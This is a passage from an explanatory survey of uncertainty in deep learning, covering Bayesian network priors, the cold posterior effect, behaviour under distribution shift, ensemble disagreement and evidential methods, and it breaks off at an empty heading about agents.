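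A model that can fit noise can still have a useful prior. Wilson and Izmailov showed this with a Gaussian process whose prior favours smooth functions. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, it got 100% of the training labels right and 10.4% of the test labels, which is chance level. When they trained the same model on the true labels, it got 54.3% of the test labels right.

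They also estimated the evidence, p(D), for a Bayesian network and found that it fell steadily as they replaced more labels with random ones. A prior that didn't favour structure would have given every labelling the same probability. This result is the most direct answer to Gelada and Buckman, but it relies on a Laplace approximation and doesn't show that the prior favours good functions strongly enough.

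Theory offers some further support. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, start from the known result that the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the layers get wider, and prove that the exact posterior converges as well. So at least for very wide networks, a Gaussian weight prior amounts to a definite belief about functions that people can inspect. *why neural networks generalise*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, discusses a rule under which a function's probability falls exponentially with its complexity:

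P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f) + C)

K(f) is the complexity of f in bits and C is a constant. A function that takes ten more bits to describe would be about 1,000 times less probable. The post defends using several simple measures of complexity in place of the ideal one, but the probabilities come from sampling on a simplified, discrete set of functions.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested the prior by drawing the weights of a 20-layer image network from it. With a variance of 1 per weight, a typical draw put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about photographs. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the result but attributed it to the scale of the weights. Large weights produce extreme scores, which the softmax turns into near-certainty. Smaller variances gave more balanced predictions,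 and a modest amount of data corrected the scale even when the variance was large.

The choice of prior seems to matter little on familiar data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compared three priors on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate sampling method available.

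| Prior for each weight | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 86.9% | 0.024 | 0.304 |

Changing the variance of the Gaussian prior also made little difference unless it was very small, and every variance tested beat ordinary training. A suggested explanation is that with a wide prior, nearly every sampled network is overconfident, but their predictions differ, so the average can still be well calibrated.

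In the same study, more accurate sampling gave better predictions on ordinary test data than a deep ensemble did. This counts against another of Gelada and Buckman's suggestions, that Bayesian networks work in practice only because the approximations stay far from the true posterior. If that were so, more accurate sampling should have made the predictions worse.

Sommer and Rügamer still defended the plain Gaussian prior in 2026, citing recent networks that perform well with it and signs that it helps regularise very large networks. The claim that such priors are useless therefore looks wrong. But Gelada and Buckman were right that trusting a Bayesian network's uncertainty means trusting its prior, and good results on familiar test data are weak evidence about inputs for which the training data leave the prior unchanged.

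### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues' main finding concerned the posterior. They sampled from a modified version,

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is again called a temperature. Unlike the T of temperature scaling, it determines which weight settings enter the average. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times, so 50,000 images have the weight of 500,000, and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks to a tenth. As T approaches zero, only the single most probable setting is left. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) also describes a second form, which applies the power 1/T to the likelihood alone.

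If the prior and the likelihood are right, a temperature of T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. But when Wenzel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the networks they sampled at T = 1 did worse than a single ordinary network, which had 92.2% accuracy. Accuracy and log loss both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the sampled networks beat the ordinary one. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

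Other researchers had been lowering the temperature for years. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling papers that used T below 1, one because of a programming mistake and another by accident in its original code. They knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that performed well at T = 1. This calls into question the methods in the previous section, because approximating the true posterior more accurately doesn't help if that posterior predicts badly.

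They looked for the cause in three places:

- **The sampler.** On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, their minibatch sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size on CIFAR-10 didn't remove the effect either.
- **The prior.** The effect persisted at every prior variance they tried, and larger networks needed lower temperatures. They thought the prior was at least partly to blame.
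- **The likelihood.** They considered it an unlikely cause because ordinary training uses the same one successfully. A test without data augmentation (the cropped and mirrored training images mentioned in the previous section) and other practices that distort the likelihood still showed the effect, but they called it slightly inconclusive.

Izmailov and colleagues then repeated the comparison with far more computation, running full-data Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's AI chips. The CIFAR-10 run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the sampled networks had better accuracy and log loss than a deep ensemble of 50 networks. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of all the temperatures they tested.

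They attribute most of the effect to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code without it, the effect disappeared.

Data augmentation probably explains the image result, but not the film-review result, for which Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues used the same text network but changed both the sampler and the prior variance (from 1 to 1/40), so we can't tell which change mattered. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of those three factors alone, so augmentation is one of several sufficient causes.

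### What the likelihood assumes about labels

A second explanation concerns label noise. Suppose a training image is labelled "cat", and one weight setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.6. The likelihood favours the first by only 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 to 1, because the second setting treats the label as partly random. For a clear photograph that nearly everyone would label the same way, this ratio penalises the second setting too little. At T = 0.1 the ratio becomes 1.65¹⁰, or about 150 to 1.

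Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate label noise on benchmarks like CIFAR-10, which have high-quality labels. Lowering the posterior's temperature partly corrects this. Their argument fits the claim in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that the cold posterior effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, since a model that assumes noisy labels tends to fit them less closely.

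The way people build benchmarks can justify a particular temperature. Suppose two people label each image independently, and the curators keep it only if they agree. If each says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, there are three possible results:

- both say "cat": 0.9² = 0.81
- both say "dog": 0.1² = 0.01
- they disagree, and the image is left out: 0.18

If we also model the missing images, the right likelihood for a kept image labelled "cat" is 0.9², which is the usual likelihood of 0.9 raised to the power 1/T with T = 1/2. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), Aitchison first proposed curation as an explanation, but it accounts for only part of the effect.

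The example also helps with a dispute over whether a cold posterior is Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov claimed that it is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, which Wenzel and colleagues rejected. The claim holds in regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², because raising the likelihood to the power 1/T just changes the variance to Tσ². Adlam and colleagues likewise find that in Gaussian process regression, any positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under a modified prior. But in classification, squaring the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82, and this total varies with the weights. Rescaling the squared probabilities to add up to 1 would therefore change the posterior, so the claim holds only if something like the discarded images accounts for the missing 0.18.

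Augmentation also makes it unclear how many observations a photograph should count as. If training uses ten random crops of a photograph, the usual procedure averages their log-likelihoods, so the photograph counts once. Treating the crops as separate observations would count it ten times, as T = 0.1 does. The right count is between one and ten, because the crops add some information but overlap heavily. If they carried as much information as three independent photographs, the matching temperature would be 1/3.

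Sommer and Rügamer cite Kapoor and colleagues (2022), Bachmann and colleagues (2022) and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study for the view that augmentation and the choice of likelihood explain much of the effect. This would mean that Bayes' rule is sound but the usual model describes the data poorly. That seems right, but it is only a partial defence. Practitioners won't give up augmentation, and when they use it, the standard recipe at T = 1 can perform worse than an ordinary network. They can choose T on held-out data, as they would for temperature scaling, but then the spread of the posterior depends on that tuning as well as on the prior and the evidence.

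### An accurate posterior under distribution shift

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their samples on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs like those Ovadia and colleagues had used. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which had best approximated the posterior on clean images, did worst of all the methods. Deep ensembles and a minibatch sampler that needs little computation were consistently more robust, and under heavy distortion even a single ordinary network did better.

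The same group's companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), traces the failure to inputs that never varied in training. Consider one weight, w, attached to a corner pixel that was black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The network's score for the right one of two classes is

score = 2 + w × pixel

where the 2 comes from the rest of the image. In training, w × pixel was always 0, so the likelihood was the same for every value of w. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for w is then just the prior, for example a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. No number of such images would narrow it.

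In ordinary training, by contrast, weight decay pulls w to zero because nothing in the loss keeps it away. If a faulty camera later sets the pixel to 1, the ordinary network's score is still 2, which is a probability of 0.88. Each sampled Bayesian network instead adds its own random w to the score. The table shows the effect of changing one or more such pixels from 0 to 1.

| Pixels that change | Ordinary network | Average of sampled networks | Sampled networks that switch to the wrong class |
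|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 42% |

In this simple model, the average still favours the right class, and some people might welcome the lower confidence on a strange image. But in a deep network, the random contributions pass through many non-linear layers and cancel less completely, so the average can pick the wrong class.

Few pixels in real photographs are constant, but the argument also applies to combinations of pixels. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Random noise makes the pixels differ, so the difference between the weights then affects the network's output.

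The mechanism may also explain why Izmailov and colleagues' samples became much more robust to noisy images at lower temperatures. When the prior is also raised to the power 1/T, setting T = 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of an unused weight from 1 to 0.1. The companion paper proposes another remedy, which is to use a prior with little spread in directions that hardly vary in the training data.

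The Bayesian network arguably behaves correctly given its prior, which assumes that a corner pixel might matter as much as any other. Under that assumption, a bright corner pixel should cause doubt. Nobody believes the assumption, so the prior is at fault. This problem also weakens Sommer and Rügamer's argument that independent weight priors are reasonable because independent random starting weights work well in ordinary training. Weight decay can erase an unused starting weight, but the spread of an unused weight under the prior stays in the posterior permanently.

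Accurate sampling also gave little advantage in recognising unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues used each method's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from those of CIFAR-100, which shows other objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo achieved an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, while a deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A purpose-built detector scored 0.882 and 0.991. A developer who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar inputs would do better to add such a detector to an ordinary network.

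The sampler behind these results may not have reached the posterior, so its samples may miss parts of it. Separate runs closely agreed on about 91% of the CIFAR-10 predicted probabilities, but some of the weights clearly differed between runs. The explanation for the weakness under shift doesn't depend on whether the sampler reached the posterior, because an exact calculation would leave the unused weights just as uncertain.

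### Confidence in a wrong model

A posterior can become confident in a wrong hypothesis when none of the hypotheses considered is true, as in the earlier example of straight lines fitted to a curve. Under fairly general conditions, it concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This hypothesis also has the lowest expected log loss of those considered, but it can still be a poor one.

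Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but the model allows only two possibilities, an 80% chance of heads (A) and a 30% chance (B), with equal prior probability. Before any tosses, the Bayesian prediction is a 55% chance of heads. The table shows how this prediction changes if exactly half the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Odds of B over A | Predicted chance of heads | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
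| 0 | 1 to 1 | 55% | 0.698 |
| 10 | 3.9 to 1 | 40% | 0.713 |
| 100 | about 800,000 to 1 | 30% | 0.780 |

More data made the prediction worse, a possibility Wilson acknowledges. Bayesian averaging rests on the assumption that one hypothesis is correct, and it averages only to account for uncertainty about which one. Its predictions can therefore get worse with more data when the truth is a combination of hypotheses. Here, a mixture of 40% A and 60% B would predict exactly 50%.

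The posterior can also be too narrow even when its best hypothesis is right. Suppose someone measures a length 900 times, assuming that the instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre when it is really 3. With a flat prior, the posterior for the length has a standard deviation of 1/√900 = 0.033 millimetres, but the average of the measurements has a standard deviation of 3/√900 = 0.1 millimetres. A 95% interval from this posterior would contain the true length only about 49% of the time.

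Raising the temperature repairs this case. The right value is

T = true variance / assumed variance

which is 9 here. If the instrument were instead more precise than assumed, the formula would give a T below 1. The cold posterior effect may be partly of this second kind, since the usual model for images expects noisier labels than the benchmarks contain. In statistics, the better-known cases require T above 1. SafeBayes, a method by Grünwald and colleagues, chooses the temperature from the data, roughly by checking how well each tempered posterior predicts the next example from the earlier ones.

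Wilson and Izmailov go further and recommend tempering for almost any model. They argue that every model is misspecified, so a tempered posterior represents a person's beliefs more accurately than one that treats the model as true. This is reasonable advice for getting good predictions, but it is weaker as a defence of Bayesian theory because it would justify any temperature that happened to work. A single temperature also can't fix everything. For the coin, T = 10 makes 100 tosses count as 10 and reduces the log loss from 0.780 to 0.713, but the posterior still settles on B as the tosses accumulate.

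Other repairs weight the models to improve prediction instead of using their Bayes posterior probabilities. Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined models predict held-out data, so for the coin it would find the 40–60 mixture. Wenzel and colleagues describe a proposal by Masegosa that replaces the Bayes posterior with one that rewards disagreement between the networks in the average. His analysis shows that this replacement can predict better than the Bayes posterior when the model is misspecified.

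A more flexible model reduces the risk of misspecifying the function. For monthly airline passenger numbers, Wilson and Izmailov would choose a polynomial with 10,000 terms over a straight line, with a prior that favours simple curves, because the line is certainly wrong. Neural networks are also flexible, so this kind of misspecification is less of a worry than it was for classical models. But flexibility makes the results depend more on the prior, and it doesn't correct false assumptions about how the data arose, such as the assumption that examples are independent or labels are unbiased. If all the plausible networks share an error of that kind, the disagreement between them won't reveal it.

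### One probability or a set of them

Some critics would give up single probabilities. The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) gives the example of a die with two hidden faces, 1 and 2. An observer can read a 3, 4, 5 or 6, but otherwise knows only that the result was 1 or 2. If a third of many throws come up hidden, the chance of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/3. A single probability of 1/6 doesn't show that the even split between the two faces is a guess.

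The alternative is to report the whole range. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the evidence allows. A belief function can describe such a set by assigning probability to groups of outcomes, in this case 1/3 to the group "1 or 2", without dividing it between 1 and 2. Manchingal's random-set neural network is an ordinary network trained to output belief values for groups of classes. Ten classes form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them. The thesis reports better robustness and detection of unfamiliar inputs than traditional approaches.

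Bayesians answer that a posterior contains more than one number. Suppose one coin has never been tossed and another has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. With a uniform prior over each coin's chance of heads, both predictions are 50%, but the posterior is very wide for the first coin and narrow for the second. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the first prediction rises to 80% and the second to 50.1%. The spread of the posterior therefore distinguishes ignorance from a well-tested even chance.

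Critics can reply that the uniform prior is itself a precise opinion. It gives a 10% probability that the untested coin lands heads more than nine times in ten, though nothing is known about the coin to justify that figure. They would instead start from many priors. With one standard set, in which each prior has the weight of two imaginary tosses, the predicted probability of heads ranges from 0 to 100% for the untested coin, from 60 to 100% after three heads, and from 49.9 to 50.1% for the coin with 1,000 tosses. These ranges show how much each prediction depends on the choice of prior, which a single posterior doesn't show.

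Hauberg gives a more principled argument for ordinary probability. If rules for measuring plausibility agree with logic when everything is certain, and give the same result however someone combines the same knowledge, they must be the rules of probability. He tells students that they need a very good reason to use anything else. However, he starts by measuring plausibility with a single number between 0 and 1, which the critics reject. His argument is a good reason to avoid arbitrary confidence scores, but it doesn't refute credal sets.

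The practical difficulties with sets are more serious. If a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 40%, the doctor needs a further rule to act on a range of 20–60%. Ranges are also hard to score, because log loss and the Brier score apply to single probabilities. Manchingal proposes a measure that adds the distance between the prediction and the truth to a penalty for the size of the set. The user has to choose a parameter that controls the trade-off between the two, and this choice could change which method scores best.

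A developer can get some of the benefit while still using ordinary probability by computing the posterior under several priors and distrusting any prediction that changes a lot. The comparison of three priors on film reviews is a small example. It reports only average scores, which barely changed, so it doesn't show how much the predictions for individual reviews changed. For a network with millions of weights, each additional prior also requires another run that takes a lot of computation.

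## Does disagreement between models reveal what they do not know?

Most Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much plausible networks disagree. Networks that fit the training data should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, but they can also agree because they make the same mistake.

### Splitting the entropy

The standard calculation uses entropy, H, the same measure as in semantic entropy but taken over class probabilities instead of groups of answers. For N networks with predictions p₁ to p_N and average prediction p̄,

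H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + D

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the single networks represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, D, represents epistemic uncertainty. D is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, which is how much finding out which network to believe would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. It is zero when all the networks make the same prediction.

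The table applies the formula to two networks choosing between two classes. Entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| First network | Second network | Total | Average of single networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, but only the first suggests that more data would help. Two good models of a coin toss would produce the second row. In the third row, if the second class is correct, both networks are badly wrong and neither column indicates it.

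When the true model is among those considered, disagreement shrinks with more data, as it should. Jain and Bates prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads, their formula gives about 1/(2n), or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses. When none of the models considered is true, disagreement also shrinks, but the error remains. In the previous section's example of a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, disagreement was practically zero after 100 tosses, but the expected log loss was still 0.087 nats above the best possible.

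### How much of the error an ensemble exposes

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the size of this hidden error in language models. Let L̄ be the average log loss of an ensemble's members, L_ens the loss of their pooled prediction, and E the loss that no model could avoid because text is partly unpredictable. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The left side is a typical member's avoidable loss, which they equate with the member's epistemic uncertainty if it is calibrated. The first term on the right is the loss that pooling removes. They call it the spread, or the visible part, because it exists only where members disagree. The second term is invisible to the ensemble and includes every error the members share. They pool by averaging log probabilities and rescaling, so the spread at each position depends only on the predictions and can be computed without knowing the next token.

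The pair in the first row of the table pools to an even prediction. Its average loss is 1.20 and the pool's is 0.69, so the spread is 0.51. If the outcome is a coin toss, E is 0.69 and the spread accounts for all of the avoidable loss. If the first class is certain, E is zero and the spread accounts for only 42% of it. The predictions are identical in both cases, so we cannot work out how much error is left from the spread alone.

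For their main comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues built 72 ensembles from public models. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are families of language models with between 7 million and 9.7 billion parameters, and their developers trained each size several times from different random seeds. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have no such repeats, so the researchers paired models of similar size from the two generations. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. To limit overlap with the training data, they tested the models on text from web pages collected in August 2026.

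The visible part of the loss fell roughly as N^−γ and the invisible part roughly as N^−α, where N is model size.

| Models | γ, visible part | α, invisible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
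| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11–14%) |

For Delphi, a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 53%, so the visible share grows. The exponents are rough estimates. Pythia's γ in the table, for example, comes from three model sizes, and adding two smaller ones lowers it to 0.14.

Disagreement accounts for only 5% to 15% of the avoidable loss if E is the lowest loss that any tested model achieved on the same text. DataDecide's share rises from 5% at 7 million parameters to 12% at 1.3 billion, and Delphi's rises from 9% at 447 million to 14% at 9.7 billion. The true E is probably lower, which would make every share smaller. The rise with model size reverses in all the public families if E is zero, but it holds if E is above about 0.2 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' best estimate of E is 0.32 nats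 per byte.

The study is therefore evidence against treating disagreement as a measure of everything a model does not know. An ensemble whose members all agree may still have most of its avoidable error left to remove. The study also supports using ensembles to locate that error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a much stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tested which signal best predicted the smaller models' error at each position in the text. For the largest Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54% of the variation in error, compared with 10% for one model's entropy. For Pythia, the figures were 35% and 27%. Among the character models, however, entropy did better at every size. The stronger model for the Qwen pairs was itself a Qwen model, so it may share some of their errors, which this test would miss.

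After an early phase, more training data hardly changed the spread of the character models. This is odd for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce, but it fits Jain and Bates's finding, described earlier, that most of the disagreement in an ensemble comes from randomness in training.

### Cheaper ensembles lose most of the diversity

Training every member from scratch is expensive, so developers often train one network part of the way and then branch it into several, each seeing the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share of spread lost in this way is about

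0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members have in common. Branching halfway loses 63% of the spread that independent training would give, and branching with a tenth of the run remaining loses 82%. By the same formula, sharing just the first 2.5% of training costs 17%.

Low-rank adapters trained separately on one base model did worse still, with a quarter to half the spread of full networks branched from the same checkpoint. The Laplace and variational methods from an earlier section also stay close to one trained solution, so they may miss most of the disagreement that independent networks would show, even if they improve calibration, as the IVON results suggest.

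Training ensemble members to disagree doesn't help much either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a reward for diversity to the training loss, the members' predictions differed more, but each member got worse by nearly as much as the gain from pooling them.

### Would one larger model do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score (summed over classes) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.210 on a newer set collected in the same way. They also tended to improve on the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

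The link between diversity and performance is exact for the Brier score:

average Brier score of members − Brier score of ensemble = variance of the members' predictions

The variance between models' predictions shows how much averaging them improves an image's score. A larger single network improves on mostly the same images, so Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement measures an improvement that a single network can also provide.

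They then tested whether ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar data. Members did disagree more on shifted images, but single networks were also less certain there. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement differed by at most a few percentage points between familiar and shifted data. Exact Bayesian inference on a small problem did show more disagreement on shifted data when average uncertainty was matched in the same way, which is evidence against treating ensemble members as draws from the true posterior.

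In tests by Abe and colleagues, ensembles had no special robustness. They plotted performance on shifted data against performance on familiar data for well over a hundred single networks, and ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. This need not conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that wider networks did not gain the ensemble's calibration under shift, because Abe and colleagues picked a network large enough to match the ensemble on familiar data. They acknowledge that such a network can be hard to find, and they still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a model.

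Ravanbakhsh and colleagues think scale will eventually favour ensembles. A pair of models does better than one model of twice the size once the disagreement between the pair exceeds the reduction in loss from doubling the parameters. Both quantities fall as models grow, but disagreement falls more slowly, so the pair must do better at some size if both power laws continue to hold. The predicted size is very uncertain. It is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member for Pythia, with training data held fixed, and between 20 billion and 750 billion for DataDecide, with training compute held fixed. On ordinary text, most of the ensembles they measured still had a higher loss than the larger model, as Abe and colleagues would expect. On specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where disagreement was several times higher, some ensembles already had a lower loss.

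### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how disagreement between models can shrink while their ignorance stays the same. Suppose that single networks put the probability of "cat" for some image around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averages over groups of 16 networks then have a standard deviation of 0.05. Disagreement is roughly proportional to the variance, so without any new information about the image, disagreement between the groups is about a sixteenth of that between single networks, and the rest remains between the networks within each group.

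Kirsch tested 24 networks, trained on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. Disagreement between groups of networks collapsed as the groups got larger. He suspects that something similar happens inside a wide network, because each layer averages over many units. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less at about the same accuracy. He also reports that splitting large networks into sub-networks recovered some of the lost disagreement. His explanation remains a hypothesis, and he says others could fit the results.

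*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found disagreement shrinking as networks grew, even when training data were scarce. This suggests that the decline is not simply a harmless result of larger networks having learned more.

Christensen and colleagues trace part of the decline to the entropy formula. Suppose that four of five networks are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives it 99%. The average is 99.8%, and the total entropy is 0.0144 nats. The formula assigns 78% of this to aleatoric uncertainty and the rest to disagreement, its measure of epistemic uncertainty. They prove that, with two classes, no other five predictions with the same total entropy would give disagreement a larger share. The formula therefore cannot classify most of a very confident five-network ensemble's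 uncertainty as epistemic, whatever the cause of that uncertainty. With fifty networks, it can. If 49 are certain of "cat" and one gives it 90%, the average is again 99.8%, but disagreement makes up 55% of the total.

For an ensemble of N networks, the restriction applies only where the average entropy of the individual networks is below log(2)/N, which is 0.14 nats for five networks and 0.014 for fifty. For more than two classes, the exact boundary is still a conjecture, supported by simulations. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this region. When Christensen and colleagues trained image networks of 4 to 41 million parameters, disagreement's share of total entropy fell to about 20% for the largest. They don't claim that the boundary is the only cause of this drop.

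This seems to contradict the growing visible share that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report, but they divide disagreement by the avoidable loss, while Christensen and colleagues divide it by the ensemble's total entropy, which includes the randomness of the outcome. In both studies disagreement shrinks as networks grow, so an alarm with a fixed threshold chosen for a small model would go off less often on a large one.

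### Whether the two kinds can be separated

In practice, the two parts of the decomposition tend to rise and fall together. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) cites a comparison in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, depending on the method. At 0.999, sorting images by either estimate gives almost the same order. If the decomposition worked as intended, the two estimates would often move independently. For example, a blurred photograph of a common animal should score high on one, and a sharp photograph of a rare animal should score high on the other.

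Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because an ambiguous image can also be hard to learn from. To estimate how much, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) used several people's labels for each ImageNet photograph to measure its real ambiguity. This ambiguity correlated positively with the networks' epistemic estimates, but considerably less than the networks' aleatoric estimates did. Most methods therefore mix the two kinds of uncertainty more than is unavoidable.

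Methods that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in simulations may not do so consistently on real data. Christensen and colleagues describe work by Kahl and colleagues that found this when outlining objects in images. Measures of epistemic uncertainty also reflected disagreement between the human annotators, which is supposed to be aleatoric.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. If a tumour is invisible on an X-ray, the uncertainty is aleatoric for a network that only receives X-rays, but a hospital could remove that uncertainty by ordering an MRI. A system that orders tests or requests labels must therefore account for what further information it could obtain, and disagreement between networks trained on the same inputs doesn't measure that.

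### Evidential deep learning

Running several networks is costly, and evidential deep learning tries to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from one. Gillis and Trappenberg date it to work by Sensoy and colleagues in 2018. It keeps the neural network but changes its output and its loss. For each class k the network outputs an amount of evidence, eₖ, and the method sets

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ, predicted probability of class k = αₖ / S

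The numbers αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. With two classes, evidence of 0 for each gives a prediction of 50% with S = 2, which is meant to indicate ignorance. Evidence of 50 for each also gives 50%, but with S = 102, which is meant to indicate a well-tested even chance. The two cases are like the two coins in the previous section.

The trouble is that a label shows which class occurred and never how much evidence the network should claim. Suppose the first of two classes has a true probability p and the network predicts q. If the loss is the Brier score averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, its expected value is

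(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/(S + 1)

The last term falls as S rises. At p = q = 0.7, the loss is 0.229 for S = 10 and 0.212 for S = 100. Training therefore pushes the network's estimate of its evidence up without limit, whether the data contain ten relevant examples or ten million.

Developers can prevent this with a penalty on evidence, but then the penalty largely determines S. With the simplest penalty, λS, and q held at 0.7, the loss is lowest at S = √(0.21/λ) − 1, which is about 13 for λ = 0.001 and 45 for λ = 0.0001. This value doesn't depend on the number of training examples, because the loss and the penalty are both averages per example. For a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and tosses a coin, S would instead rise from 12 after 10 tosses to 102 after 100. An evidential score may still rank inputs usefully, but S is not a count of evidence. The comparison that Kirchhof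 and colleagues cite included evidential methods, and they also showed the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty.

Posterior Networks, introduced in 2020, partly address this objection by basing the evidence for a prediction on how densely the training examples cover the region around the input. The uncertainty estimate therefore depends on a model of the inputs as well as on the labels.

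### Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem

Researchers often judge measures of epistemic uncertainty by whether they pick out inputs unlike the training data. But an input can be unfamiliar without being difficult. A network may correctly add numbers it never saw together in training, and a classifier may recognise a cat in a drawing style absent from its training set. Models can also lack knowledge about inputs that look familiar, for instance when a rare disease looks like a common one on a scan and all the networks choose the common one.

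A classifier's probabilities estimate p(y | x), the chance of each class given the input, on the assumption that one of the classes is right. They do not measure whether x resembles the training data, which depends on p(x), the distribution of the inputs. Given an image of a house number, a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles can only score those ten classes, and the members of an ensemble may well agree on which one fits best.

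Christensen and colleagues withheld three classes during training and found that the aleatoric score often detected them better than the epistemic score. Detection also improved in larger networks while disagreement between models fell, and Kirsch found slightly better detection in wider networks on his digit task. Detection tests depend only on how a measure ranks the inputs, so a measure can do well even if its values are far too small to represent ignorance. Detection performance is therefore weak evidence of whether a method measures epistemic uncertainty.

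Systems that have to reject unfamiliar inputs can measure familiarity directly. Some methods compute how far an input's internal representation is from the average of each class, and others estimate how densely training examples fill the region around it. Gillis and Trappenberg rate three such methods, DUQ, DUE and DDU, among the best at detection, though each needs only one pass through one network. This agrees with the earlier result that a purpose-built detector separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs far better than an ensemble or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. Such a detector doesn't flag errors on familiar inputs, so it can complement disagreement between models but not replace it.

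### Agents that can ask

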